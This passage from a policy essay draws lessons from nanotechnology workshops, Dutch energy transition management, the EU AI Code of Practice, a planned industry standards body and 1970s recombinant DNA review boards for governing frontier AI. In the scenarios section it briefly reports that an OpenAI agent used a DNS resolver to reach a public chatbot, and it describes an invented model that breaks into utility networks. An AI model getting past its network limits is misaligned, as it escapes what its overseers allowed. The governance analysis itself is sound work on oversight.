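### What participants did afterwards

Van Merkerk interviewed the participants again two months later, because enthusiasm from a workshop often fades once people return to work. By then 85% had changed their scenario, at least in its details, and 75% said they now took more people or more issues into account. About a quarter of that 75%, or roughly one participant in five, had changed their strategy in some way. One planned to involve more parties, such as the government. Some had also stopped mentioning applications that had looked unpromising in the workshop.

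Participants took very little action. A few arranged to meet each other or took an idea further inside their organisation, but no insider started anything with an outsider, which was the kind of contact the exercise was meant to encourage. One scientist explained that projects already under way couldn't change, so any effect would have to wait for new ones. The results were self-reported, with no comparison group. People tend to be generous about an event they have attended, so the learning figures are probably too high. The same generosity would inflate reports of action, which makes the lack of action more believable.

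NanoNed's researchers ran almost twenty workshops and found that they did worse when participants had little at stake. Douglas Robinson, another NanoNed researcher, spent years visiting laboratories, conferences and planning meetings in a European nanotechnology network. In 2004 the scientists regarded social researchers as intruders, but Robinson gradually became a familiar and sometimes useful visitor. However, an analyst who depends on scientists' goodwill for access can start to see things their way, or end up working as their assistant.

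Haico te Kulve studied food packaging, where firms hoped to use nanomaterials to keep food fresh. Producers and retailers were reluctant to invest because they didn't know how consumers would react or what regulators would require, so everyone waited for someone else to go first. Te Kulve wrote three scenarios for how this waiting game might end. In the first, research led only to niche products. In the second, the prospect of strict rules drove small firms away, while large ones welcomed the certainty. In the third, a few entrepreneurs persuaded consumer organisations to join a consortium by offering them some influence over the products.

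Te Kulve also found waiting games in drug delivery (*Anticipatory Interventions and the Co-Evolution of Nanotechnology and Society*, 2011). A scenario can show a group how it is stuck, but someone still has to take the risk of moving first. Coenen, Wiarda and colleagues used scenarios with Dutch policymakers planning infrastructure that reuses its materials (*Mission-Oriented Transition Assessment as a reflective approach to mission governance*, 2025). They report gains in awareness and preparedness similar to van Merkerk's.

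### Who stays away, and who isn't asked

Attendance at these workshops is voluntary, and firms that attend decide what to reveal. In *Constructing Productive Engagement* (2011), te Kulve and Rip contrast Monsanto, which refused to discuss its genetically modified products with civil society groups, with DuPont, which worked with the group Environmental Defense on a framework for the risks of nanomaterials. The method is therefore likely to reach firms that are already willing to engage with critics, which need it least.

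Attendance doesn't guarantee an exchange either. The European project NanoCap ended with an event at the European Parliament where campaigners and trade unions presented papers on subjects such as workplace safety. *Creating Inquiry Between Technology Developers and Civil Society Actors* reports that the scientists and industry representatives present hardly responded. The whole group generally discussed a point only when a moderator called it a common concern.

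Audley Genus and Anne-Marie Coles criticised constructive technology assessment in 2005 for its limits on public participation, and in 2006 Genus proposed rethinking it as a democratic discussion. Its practitioners answer that they aim for better technology, not democracy, and that inviting people with no power over the outcome can be an empty exercise. There is some evidence for the second point. Te Kulve and Rip cite a review of British public events on nanotechnology, which found that scientists and the public understood each other better afterwards but that the events had no clear link to policy.

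That is a fair defence of the workshops, but it leaves out people who bear a risk without any power. Leaving them out can also make an agreement fragile. In France, researchers and local groups together designed a field trial of genetically modified vines, but other critics of the technology destroyed the vines in August 2010.

Genus and Stirling's deeper objection is that much work on responsible innovation neglects power, and gives more attention to how to carry out the plans of incumbents (the established companies and agencies) than to which plans to choose. Developers often welcome and fund the workshops, so participants in a lab-on-a-chip workshop can easily discuss how to introduce the chips but will rarely ask whether anyone should. The British climate assembly had the same limit because of the question that the parliamentary committees set.

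### A public dialogue without the developers

The Dutch government tried almost the opposite approach. The Rathenau Institute's *Ten lessons for a nanodialogue* (2009) recorded that policymakers, businesses and scientists wanted to stop nanotechnology becoming "the next GM". An independent committee ran a national dialogue from March 2009 to January 2011. It had a budget of €4 million, according to NANO2ALL's *Dutch Societal Dialogue on Nanotechnology*.

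The committee received about 120 proposals for activities and funded 35. Krabbenborg, who led one of them, describes what went wrong in *A democratic inquiry launched and lost*. The chair wanted government and industry kept "at quite some distance" so that society would set the agenda. But the public knew little about nanotechnology, and the people who could have explained their plans and answered for them were mostly absent from the debate or there only to lecture. Because it preferred reasoned discussion, the committee also turned down an environmental group's proposal to bring naked women wearing nanocosmetics to the square outside parliament.

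The reporting did the most damage. Every two months project leaders filled in a form with three questions about management, three about how many people they had reached and one about findings. Some projects raised ethical questions, but almost none of these appeared in the committee's final report, which instead described a ten per cent rise in public knowledge. The government had decided beforehand to use only the committee's reports, so it never dealt with the questions left out. Krabbenborg and Mulder (2015), in *Upstream Public Engagement in Nanotechnology*, put part of the blame on wider institutional habits, which left organisers with plenty of tools for measuring a publicity campaign but few for recording an argument.

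NANO2ALL reproduces a more favourable assessment by Wiebe Bijker, a scholar of technology, that participants trusted the process and discussed most of the relevant questions. The government replied in September 2011 but left further dialogue mainly to existing organisations. Pieter van Broekhuizen, who advised several projects, thought the lasting result was an agreement between employers and unions on provisional reference values for nanomaterials at work, but he also said the dialogue could be seen as "a large window dressing operation". Work on those values had begun in 2008, before the dialogue, and the people who agreed on them had to work with the materials or employ those who did. The agreement may therefore owe more to ordinary bargaining than to the public events.

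### What carries over to frontier AI

Collingridge's dilemma applies to frontier AI on a much shorter timescale. Before a training run, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. A few months later, the company may have a finished model and a launch date. Control is still possible then, as OpenAI showed by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Collingridge's advice to keep options open is also a reason to offer a model through the company's own servers rather than publish its weights, because the company can withdraw the service but can't recall copies of the weights.

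Van Merkerk's scientist couldn't change a project already under way, so the best time for a workshop is probably before a company commits to a training run, or while it is rewriting its safety framework, as OpenAI has been doing since August. A workshop in the week before a launch would probably teach people a lot without changing anything.

For a model that can break into computer systems, the outsiders should include the people who run water utilities and hospitals, the makers of the software they use, and insurers. Te Kulve and Rip recall that the reinsurer Swiss Re published a report in 2004 on the risks of nanoparticles, which turned a disputed worry into a legitimate concern. A company can ignore a campaigner more easily than an insurer that won't cover its customers. The group should also include members of the public, perhaps former members of a citizens' assembly, so that someone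 will vote for an issue like privacy.

Food companies were in a waiting game over investment. AI companies race to build, but they wait for each other before adopting expensive safeguards. They could use a scenario to work through what would happen if one of them moved first, but it can't provide the trust or inspection that moving first would require.

An analyst would also need to spend time inside the companies, as Robinson did in the nanotechnology laboratories. Nanotechnology researchers eventually welcomed this because they were under pressure to show that they were acting responsibly. AI companies are under similar pressure, but they have more to hide and can end a visit whenever they like. An analyst should therefore have a written agreement on how long the access lasts and what they may publish.

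### A scenario in place of a secret

Scenarios also let people discuss a danger without seeing the evidence for it. In the invented case described earlier, a model broke into eleven of forty replica networks, and one of its attacks works on pump software that will take ninety days to repair. The developer wants to give twelve security firms early access. An organiser who has read the test results under a confidentiality agreement invites utility managers, a hospital, an insurer and some local residents to discuss the plan. The participants can't see the results, so the organiser writes three scenarios.

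| Scenario | Networks entered, out of 40 | Time to repair the worst flaw | What the workshop recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 14 days | Give the firms access |
| B | 12 | 30 days | Give the firms access, and warn the utilities |
| C | 25 | 120 days | Wait until the utilities have installed the repair |

The closed group has to apply this advice to the real result, which matches none of the scenarios. The eleven networks entered make the case look like B, where the advice is to give the firms access, but the ninety days to repair make it look more like C, where the advice is to wait. The closed group can choose which scenario to follow, so it is again making the decision in private.

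Writing more scenarios won't solve this. If four features of the case matter and each can be low, medium or high, there are 81 combinations, and participants can discuss only three or four in an afternoon. Asking participants for their reasons works better. Suppose the utility managers say they rejected C because their staff can run the pumps by hand for only about thirty days. The closed group can then refuse early access in any case where the repair will take longer than thirty days. Under this rule, the developer has to wait. The secret tests could not have revealed the thirty-day limit, because it depends on the utilities and not on the model.

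The choice of scenarios can reveal information about the flaw. Suppose an attacker thinks the flaw is equally likely to be in water, hospitals, banks or railways, and knows that the organiser always includes the real sector. If the organiser writes about water and one other sector chosen at random, the probability the attacker gives to water rises from one in four to one in two. Covering all four sectors does not change that probability, but it takes the whole afternoon, leaving no time to vary the repair period or anything else. An organiser who hasn't seen the results can't leak them, but may spend the afternoon on dangers unrelated to the model.

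Scenarios also contain only what somebody thought of. Few people would have written one in which an AI agent used a DNS resolver to reach a public chatbot, as an OpenAI agent did in September. A scenario also doesn't show how likely it is. That is a serious problem if participants are deciding whether to worry at all, but less so if they are only setting limits, since the closed group can estimate the probability.

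Real evidence can also force people to change their minds. A developer who sees the test results has to explain the eleven networks. In the workshop, the same developer could call scenario B far-fetched, and the utility managers could not know that something very like it had already happened. The organiser would know, but has promised to say nothing. The ground rules should therefore let the organiser call a scenario realistic without explaining why. Attackers would learn a little from that, so the organiser should only describe general kinds of danger this way, never a particular system.

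## Choosing the members of the closed group: Dutch transition management

A scenario workshop leaves the real test results with the closed group, which decides which scenario the results resemble, so it matters who belongs to that group. The Dutch government has tried one way of choosing members, called transition management. From 2001 it invited small groups to work out how the country should get its energy fifty years later. The method includes a theory about whom to invite and why they should start in private, and researchers have counted who got the seats.

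### The transition arena

In this theory, a transition is a change in a whole system that takes at least a generation, such as the Dutch move from coal to natural gas. Incumbents have investments, rules and habits that suit the existing system, so they tend to improve it rather than replace it. Alternatives grow in niches, which are small settings where people can try something different. Organisers therefore look for innovators who work in a niche or on the edge of an established institution.

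Loorbach, van der Brugge and Taanman, in *Governance in the energy transition*, describe the method as a repeating cycle. In a transition arena, a few pioneers agree on what is wrong with the system and draw up a long-term vision. They then bring in companies, officials and campaigners, who negotiate an agenda with several paths towards the vision. Entrepreneurs and officials try out the paths in small experiments. People review the work at every stage and should revise the vision as they learn. Nobody has to pick a winning technology at the start, which makes sense because experts have often picked wrongly.

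DRIFT, a research institute in Rotterdam, designs arenas for paying clients. Its *Transitie-arenas* gives the size of an arena as about 15 to 25 "changemakers", who may be entrepreneurs, researchers, policy workers or artists. All of them already work on alternatives, and they attend in a personal capacity. *An experiential guide for Transition Arenas* (Notermans, von Wirth and Loorbach, 2022) gives the usual number as 10 to 20. The same people attend four to six sessions, held a month or two apart. Each session lasts three to five hours and often includes dinner. The organisers present the results at a public event at the end.

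The organisers first interview candidates, preferably in person and for about an hour. They want people who agree that the system needs fundamental change, though not necessarily on what should replace it. Candidates should also have a personal connection to the subject and be able to do more than repeat their employer's position. The guide recommends looking for varied backgrounds and for people who are half inside the system and half outside it.

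An arena starts small and informal partly so that members can speak candidly, as on the first day of the Bank of England's meetings. This also protects new ideas while they are still weak, by giving the pioneers time to agree on an alternative before incumbents attack it. Notermans and colleagues therefore advise against admitting people who invite themselves to the sessions. The organisers can interview them instead, and tell them about the results when the arena is about two thirds done.

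This advice comes from an institute that sells arenas, and it is based on interviews with the institute's own staff about ten of these arenas. But the institute openly reports failures. In an arena on long-term care, the organisers didn't involve the health ministry closely enough, and the ministry didn't take up the results. In an arena on inland shipping, few people with the right knowledge were available because the client was a province and the industry is national. In a Rotterdam neighbourhood, by contrast, the organisers deliberately left the city government out of their team because the gap between it and the residents was so wide.

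### Who ran the Dutch energy programme

In 2000 the environment ministry gave two researchers, Jan Rotmans and René Kemp, less than four months and a budget of €83,000 to develop the idea for its next national plan. In *Transitioning policy*, Kemp and Rotmans (2009) recall that energy experts openly doubted the idea at the first meeting, and that one thought it merely fashionable. Officials liked it better once the researchers reduced it to five rules of thumb, such as keeping options open. The government adopted the approach in 2001.

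The economics ministry then took charge of the energy part. Loorbach and Kemp, in *Innovation policy for the Dutch energy transition*, say this surprised many people, because the ministry's main goal had been to serve business interests. It probably took up the idea mainly to attract green energy companies to the Netherlands. Kemp and Rotmans remember an official saying openly that the ministry would now handle the matter itself, and the two researchers had little direct part in the programme until 2006.

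The ministry had already sketched four possible futures for 2050 and looked for energy options that would work in all of them. It turned these options into themes and set up a platform for each, which served as an arena. The ministry chose the platforms' chairs for their experience and contacts. According to Loorbach and colleagues, the chairs then chose the members, often from their own networks, mainly for what they could contribute to new technologies or markets. By 2007 there were six platforms, whose members Kemp, Rotmans and Loorbach counted in *Assessing the Dutch Energy Transition Policy* (2007).

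| Platform | Business | Science | NGOs | Government | Intermediaries | Total | Some of the paths it chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green resources | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 | Biomass imports, sustainable chemistry |
| New gas | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | Clean fossil fuels, energy-efficient greenhouses |
| Chain efficiency | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 | Precision farming, efficient paper production |
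| Sustainable mobility | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 16 | Hybrid cars, biofuels, hydrogen vehicles |
| Sustainable electricity | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | Renewable sources, electricity networks |
| Built environment | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 11 | Energy improvements to buildings, removing institutional barriers |
| All six | 35 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 72 | 28 official paths |

("Intermediaries" are people from local and provincial government, a state agency or national advisory boards.)

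Business held 49% of the 72 seats. NGOs (non-governmental organisations, such as environmental groups) held 12.5%, but seven of their nine seats were on the mobility and built environment platforms, and two platforms had none. Business and science together held 51 seats, or 71%. If the platforms had decided by a two-thirds vote across all the seats, those two groups could have passed any proposal on their own.

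The built environment platform had the most even membership, with four seats each for business and NGOs. It was also the only platform whose paths were all non-technological, concentrating on institutions and incentives for saving energy. The even membership may explain this, but there are other possible reasons. The ministry's advisers had already asked the platforms to pay more attention to non-technical questions, and housing involves more of these than gas does.

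A seat on a platform was valuable because the platforms chose the official paths, and an experiment had to belong to one of these paths to qualify for the €35 million the government had set aside. It also had to give the parties involved an important role and set learning goals for each partner. The government helped fund, for example, a Rotterdam company that planned to heat 4,500 homes with industrial waste heat. The ministry's budget for transition policy rose from about €200,000 in 2000 to roughly €80 million in 2005, although part of that was existing money under a new name.

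In 2005 the government added a task force of about 15 senior figures, led by Rein Willems, the head of Shell's Dutch company. In its May 2006 action plan, the task force asked the government to double spending on energy innovation to €2 billion a year and to fund this from the general budget instead of special taxes. It also wanted a new coal-gasification plant and a new nuclear plant. The platforms did not like this, and nuclear power never became an official path. So incumbents disagreed among themselves, and the platforms did not simply do what Willems wanted.

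### Capture, and the replies

A body is captured when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to change or control. Kern and Smith (2008), in *Restructuring energy systems for sustainability?*, found that the Dutch programme had achieved a good deal but risked capture by the incumbent energy companies and agencies, which would undermine its original ambitions. Hendriks, in *On inclusion and network governance*, looked for representatives of the people affected by energy decisions who either spoke for an organised interest, such as a consumer association, or resembled the affected public in their circumstances. She found that industry and government elites dominated, and called the result a "democratic disconnect".

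Supporters of the method conceded much of this. Kemp and colleagues, two of whom had invented the approach, wrote that outsiders were "scarcely involved" and that the task force consisted mainly of established players trying to defend their own interests. They thought the original model was sound but the ministry had applied only part of it.

But the model itself was partly at fault. Loorbach and Kemp wrote that setting a long-term vision is "by definition not a democratic process" and is a job for strategic actors in an arena. This leaves open who chooses those actors. In *Policy design without democracy?*, Hendriks (2009) later studied how people in the programme justified their work and found that the dominant argument was that experts and elites know best.

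The programme's decisions are better evidence of capture than its membership. In early discussions the participants agreed that solar and wind power were "not innovative enough" to belong in at least the first phases. By 2007 the government had no plans to phase out any unsustainable technology, and the programme had not changed energy taxes or environmental rules. Subsidies for new projects cost the established companies nothing, while higher taxes and closures would have cost them a lot. This pattern doesn't prove capture, since governments everywhere find it easier to hand out money than to raise taxes. And in 2003 a coalition of companies and environmental groups asked for a European emissions trading system with clear long-term limits, which would have cost many of the companies money.

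Kemp and colleagues defend the programme by noting that several invited groups declined. The Consumentenbond, the largest Dutch consumer organisation, said it knew too little about energy innovation. That is a fair point, and patients' groups and trade unions will give the same answer to anyone who organises a closed group on AI. But an organisation can acquire the knowledge if somebody pays for the time and training, and the refusals don't explain why the chairs recruited from their own networks.

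The ministry did try to bring in other views. It set up an advisory group of prominent people, mostly from outside the energy field and including several former ministers, to make sure that policy took account of public acceptance and quality of life. These critics had experience and standing, but they advised from outside the platforms, which were choosing the paths.

A more interesting defence is that a low profile helps a programme continue. An energy transition lasts longer than any government, so the programme has to outlive the politicians who started it. The Dutch programme survived four changes of government, and Kemp and colleagues say this was because few politicians paid attention to it in the first five years. On this view, publicity would have made it a target.

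The way the programme ended weakens this defence. In April 2008 the government replaced the task force with a similar board, the Regieraad Energietransitie. The centre-right cabinet that took office in October 2010 wound the programme down and replaced it with the "top sectors" policy, in which business leaders, researchers and officials set research agendas for nine industries, including energy, where Dutch firms were already strong. The cabinet wanted an industrial policy and had little interest in a fifty-year change of system.

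Low visibility probably made this easier. The programme had never become an important issue in parliament, and few voters would have noticed that it had gone. Its networks among companies fitted easily into the new policy, but the ambition with the weakest defenders, to replace the existing system, disappeared. The lesson for an AI body is that secrecy about its existence or membership gives it a few quiet years at most, and leaves it without public support when a government decides to close it.

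### Pioneers and incumbents in AI

The arena's approach to choosing members does not suit frontier AI, because the pioneers are also the incumbents. In Dutch energy, the pioneers were small firms and activists who stood to gain from change, while the incumbents were large companies that stood to lose. In frontier AI, an organiser who looked for innovators already working on the next system would end up inviting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies whose models the closed group has to judge.

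The arena's selection interview would also pick the wrong people for a closed group that judges dangerous capabilities. It selects people who agree that change is necessary, which helps a group that has to imagine an alternative, since members don't have to spend the first three sessions arguing about whether there is a problem. A group that judges a dangerous capability needs members who disagree about how likely the danger is. If they all start out convinced that the model is safe, or all convinced that it is dangerous, nobody will look for mistakes in the test. It would be better to ask candidates what evidence would change their minds, and to reject anyone who can't think of any, whichever side they are on.

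Attending in a personal capacity also means less in this setting. An employee who does so doesn't have to defend the company's official position, which is useful, but may still own shares in the company or want to keep the job.

Other parts of the method carry over well. Fixed membership lets people build trust, and starting in private lets them think aloud. The long-term care arena shows why someone with the power to act on the result should be close to the process. In an AI company, that means an executive who can stop a launch, although they should probably attend without a vote.

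Membership also matters more when the group's mandate is loose. The Dutch platforms set the goals as well as the paths, so their members' values shaped everything that followed. A closed group that applies a line set by the public, such as holding a model back when the chance of danger exceeds 10%, has fewer opportunities to substitute its own preferences. It still makes many judgements when measuring that chance, as in the dispute over whether replica networks are easier to attack than real utilities, and the choice of members can decide the outcome.

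### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary text that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, including its reporting duties. The Act gives participants unequal roles in drawing up a code. The European Commission's AI Office may invite developers to take part, while campaigners, academics and other companies "may support the process".

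The AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024 with an online plenary of nearly 1,000 people. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and policy researchers, ran four working groups and wrote the text. Participants commented on three drafts before the AI Office published the final version in July 2025. The chairs also held separate workshops for developers, and the AI Office promised the other participants minutes.

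Developers were a small minority in the plenary, and none of the thirteen people who wrote the draft worked for one. But everyone in the workshops was a developer, apart from the chairs and officials. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the workshops gave the big companies privileged access. Reporters Without Borders had already left the process in December 2024, objecting that the draft did too little to protect reliable information.

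Outsiders cannot easily settle the complaint about access. Between the first draft and the third, large-scale discrimination moved from the risks that developers had to assess to those they only had to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested. The change suited the developers, but the chairs may have had their own reasons to want a shorter list of risks that had to be assessed. A public record of who asked for each change, and what the chairs answered, would have let outsiders judge the complaint.

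Separate sessions made sense because developers know things about their models that nobody else does, and they won't discuss them in front of 1,000 people, some of whom work for competitors. A private meeting to hear evidence does little harm if other people write the text. It becomes a problem when participants also negotiate the text there, because people who are absent can't object. A chair could prevent this by hearing only facts in the closed session and accepting proposed wording only in writing, for everyone to read.

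Openness also didn't guarantee that companies would accept the result. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The second case is the industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and its founders want it running around the turn of the year, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

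The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order had too little support inside the Trump administration. Li Jia (2026), in a Chinese-language summary for the financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

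Li describes a working group that has discussed several people for the leading posts. The people discussed for chief executive or chair include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano. The working group had not yet contacted some of the people on the list, so it shows little more than the kind of person the companies are considering.

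By the Dutch categories, three of the six come from government, one from business and two from research. By that count, business dominates the group less than it did the Dutch platforms. But Christiano fits several categories, because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US government's AI testing centre. None of the six was chosen to represent people who bear the risk, such as hospital staff or utility customers. The companies are drawing up the list, much as the Dutch ministry picked the chairs.

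| | Dutch energy platforms | EU Code of Practice | Standards Authority (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the participants | The ministry chose the chairs, who chose the members | Interested groups applied; the AI Office chose the chairs | A working group from the three companies |
| Place of industry | 35 of 72 seats | None of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs; all the guests at the separate workshops | All three founders; other seats undecided |
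| Place of people who bear the risk | 9 NGO seats; the consumer association declined | In the plenary, among nearly 1,000 others | None so far |
| Public body that can overrule it | The ministry | The European Commission | None yet |

The Authority would define which models count as frontier models and so need assessment, set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Li reports that the working group has not decided whether the Authority should also run tests itself, and Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Li expects Meta and many developers of open models to be outside the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will keep competitors out.

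That fear matches the Dutch experience with official paths, where the members' choices determined who could get public money. A standard that requires a large security team costs OpenAI little but might put a small competitor out of business. It might also be a good safety rule. Founders who write the rule will find it hard to tell whether they want it for safety or to hurt competitors, and outsiders will find it harder.

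As Austin objected, the Authority has no federal regulator behind it, unlike FINRA, the stockbrokers' body it is modelled on. FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more public governors than industry governors. If the companies also copied that rule, the Authority would start with a better balance than any Dutch platform had.

Congress could create the missing regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would establish one in the Commerce Department, with power to block dangerous models. One is still a discussion draft, and none has passed. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The regulator may not exist by then, so the companies will probably choose their first auditors before anyone can certify them.

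### Rules for membership

Someone other than the developer should choose the chair, and the chair shouldn't choose the members alone. The Dutch ministry picked well-connected chairs, who invited the people they knew. This excluded others, though probably not on purpose. An organiser can avoid this by taking nominations from several bodies, such as a regulator, a scientific academy, an association of hospitals and a citizens' assembly, and by publishing who nominated each person.

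The number of seats each group gets should depend on the voting rule. In a hypothetical group of fifteen, five members work for developers, four are independent technical specialists, three come from exposed services such as hospitals and water utilities, and three are former members of a citizens' assembly. Recommending a release takes ten votes. The developers and specialists have nine between them, so even if they all agree, they have to persuade at least one member from the exposed services or the citizens' assembly. With a simple majority of eight, the developers would need only three of the specialists and could ignore everyone else.

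One mislabelled seat can undo this. If one of the three people from exposed services also advises a developer for a fee, the developers may already have their tenth vote, and a category such as "science" or "NGO" wouldn't reveal it. Members should therefore declare their employment, shares, research grants and consulting work for the past few years, and the organiser should publish the declarations even if the discussions are secret. None of the tests for secrecy justifies hiding who pays a member, except in the rare case where a name would expose someone to real danger.

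A stricter design would give developers no votes. Their staff would attend as witnesses, explain the tests and leave before the group decides. The group would lose some knowledge, because specialists often think of the important question late in the discussion, after the witnesses have left, though it could call the witnesses back. That loss seems acceptable when the decision concerns one company's model, but less so when the group is writing standards that several companies must be able to follow.

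People who carry the risk need pay, training and time to prepare, or they will decline to join, as the Consumentenbond did. If an organisation still refuses, the organiser should publish the refusal, offer the seat to a similar group and leave it empty until someone accepts. Giving the seat to another expert would keep the total at fifteen, which would hide the shift in balance towards experts.

### Signs of capture

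Capture usually develops slowly, and the members may not notice it, since they agree with one another. The Dutch programme showed most of the signs by its fifth or sixth year.

| Sign | In the Dutch programme | What to check in an AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Members come from one network | Chairs often recruited people they knew | Who nominated each member, and who pays them |
| Options vanish before outsiders arrive | Participants left out solar and wind early on | A public list of rejected options, with reasons |
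| The members' choices control access to benefits | Only official paths qualified for the subsidy | Whether a standard requires something only the founders have |
| A smaller, more senior group appears above the first | The task force led by the head of Shell Netherlands | Whether important decisions have moved to a new committee |
| Decisions rarely cost the members anything | Subsidies arrived; new taxes and closures did not | How often the group has held back a member's model |

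The last sign is the most useful, because a company can't satisfy it by changing who is invited, but it takes many decisions to become informative. Suppose an unbiased group would hold back one model in five. The chance that it approves ten in a row is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%, so ten straight approvals are weak evidence of capture. The chance of twenty in a row is about 1%, which would be hard to explain as luck.

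Nobody knows the true rate for frontier models, and it would fall if developers got much better at safety. A regulator could learn more by occasionally sending the group an old or invented case in which the evidence clearly exceeds the public's line, without saying it is a test. A captured group could still pass if it recognised the case, so the regulator would have to make it look like the others.

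## Giving outsiders access to confidential evidence

Even when a closed group is well balanced, everyone else has to rely on its account of the confidential evidence. Outsiders who see that evidence can check the account, but how useful their check is depends on who appoints them, what they may see, what they may say afterwards and who can remove them.

Biologists faced this problem in the early 1970s, when researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and nobody knew how dangerous the products might be. In 1976 an American city and the British government each set up a mixed group to deal with the risks. The American group worked in the open and the British one in confidence.

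### Cambridge: residents as judges

Harvard University wanted to build a recombinant DNA laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at the second strictest of four safety levels. Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) reports that Harvard announced a public meeting in the small ads of a local newspaper without mentioning recombinant DNA. After a weekly paper exposed the plan, the city council held two hearings before overflowing audiences. *Current Opinion*, by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, reports that the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" halt to the riskier experiments. The council also voted to create the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

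In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen the members. He rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutrals, because the two sides would try to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, since the dispute had begun among scientists and few who understood it had open minds. Instead he approached residents, including a businessman who had been mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a specialist in infectious diseases. The members weren't all neutral, since one of them, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, was aligned with Science for the People.

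The board needed little confidential information. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds most American medical research, had released its safety guidelines on the day of the first hearing, and scientists on both sides had supplied their arguments. The board could ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and for reports from their internal safety committees. It could not compel them to answer, but the city could use its public health powers to forbid the work, so the universities had good reason to cooperate.

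The members acted as a "citizens' court" and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", which nobody could have provided for an untried technique. In practice they accepted less, and advised letting the research go ahead with precautions beyond the NIH's. Laboratories would have to use specially weakened bacteria, test new organisms for resistance to antibiotics, and check whether bacteria had got into their workers' intestines. Each university's safety committee would also include a community member with no ties to the university.

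The council voted nine to none to adopt these rules in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance banned the most hazardous experiments, set fines of $200 a day and created a permanent oversight committee, which had to give laboratory staff a way to report violations. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the rules forbade work he could legally do under the NIH's guidelines. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, prominent scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work to The Harvard Crimson.

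The permanent committee lasted less well. By 1979 it had lost too many members to enforce the rules, which the city had accidentally repealed in 1978. Officials discovered this in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory. An outside check can lapse without anyone deciding to end it, so whoever designs one should make someone responsible for filling empty seats.

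In about five months, residents without scientific training were therefore able to question experts, improve on the experts' rules and reach a decision that both sides respected. But they never had to handle a dangerous secret, and they couldn't have done the same job with test results that nobody could publish. A similar board could judge how an AI company should contain its models during training, or how quickly staff must respond to an alarm.

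### Britain: sworn members and company secrets

Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which first met in December 1976, advised laboratories on the precautions each proposed experiment needed. *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell, 1984) describes a planned membership of nineteen: a chairman, eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists speaking for laboratory staff, four people representing the public interest and two representing management. Scientists were therefore a minority, which was new for a body overseeing scientific research.

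The education ministry appointed all the members. It consulted the unions and the companies about their seats but published no criteria for choosing the public-interest members. The first list, in Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament, named the chairman and twelve others, including managers from the drug company Beecham and the chemical company ICI. The union members came later.

By February 1978 the group had received 102 proposals from 27 centres. Submission was voluntary at first, but from August that year the law required companies as well as universities to submit proposals, and the Health and Safety Executive could inspect laboratories and prosecute. In the United States, by contrast, the NIH's guidelines applied only to research funded by the NIH or cooperating federal agencies.

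Because the group covered companies, it had to handle their secrets. All the members had signed the Official Secrets Act, but the Act protected government property and probably not a company's plans. Companies feared that they would lose a patent if they showed the group a proposal, or that members with ties to rival firms would pass the proposal on. The four union members respected the need for confidentiality but refused to sign any agreement that might stop them from doing their duty to the workers they represented.

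In December 1977 the group adopted a six-month compromise. A company could ask the chairman for special treatment. If he granted it, members with a conflicting interest had to withdraw and could not see the company's information. The rest had to sign a declaration of confidentiality and could disclose the information only with the company's permission. The union members abstained from the vote and had not signed by the following month, according to Hansard (1978).

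The compromise could give the experts a majority. They held eight of the group's nineteen seats (42%), but would hold eight of thirteen (62%) if the four union and two management members all stayed out. A parliamentary committee complained that the group apparently had "first and second class members". Shirley Williams, the education secretary, had told the committee that the compromise probably went further than any other country had gone in regulating private research.

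Russell defends the compromise, arguing that it affected few proposals and that union members were unlikely to assess the technical details anyway but could at least make sure that somebody did. The numbers support the first point. I don't think the second is sound, because union members are there to notice what experts take for granted, and they have to see a proposal to do that.

The unions' refusal points to a problem that the compromise avoided without solving. In the invented case of the water utilities, suppose a utility manager in the closed group learns that an attack works on pump software her staff use. A promise of complete secrecy would prevent her from protecting her customers for ninety days, but if she refused to make it, she would lose her seat in the group and her say in the decision she came to help make. A better agreement would let her warn named security staff at the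 affected utilities, under the same promise of secrecy, and would require the developer to warn the software's maker by a fixed date.

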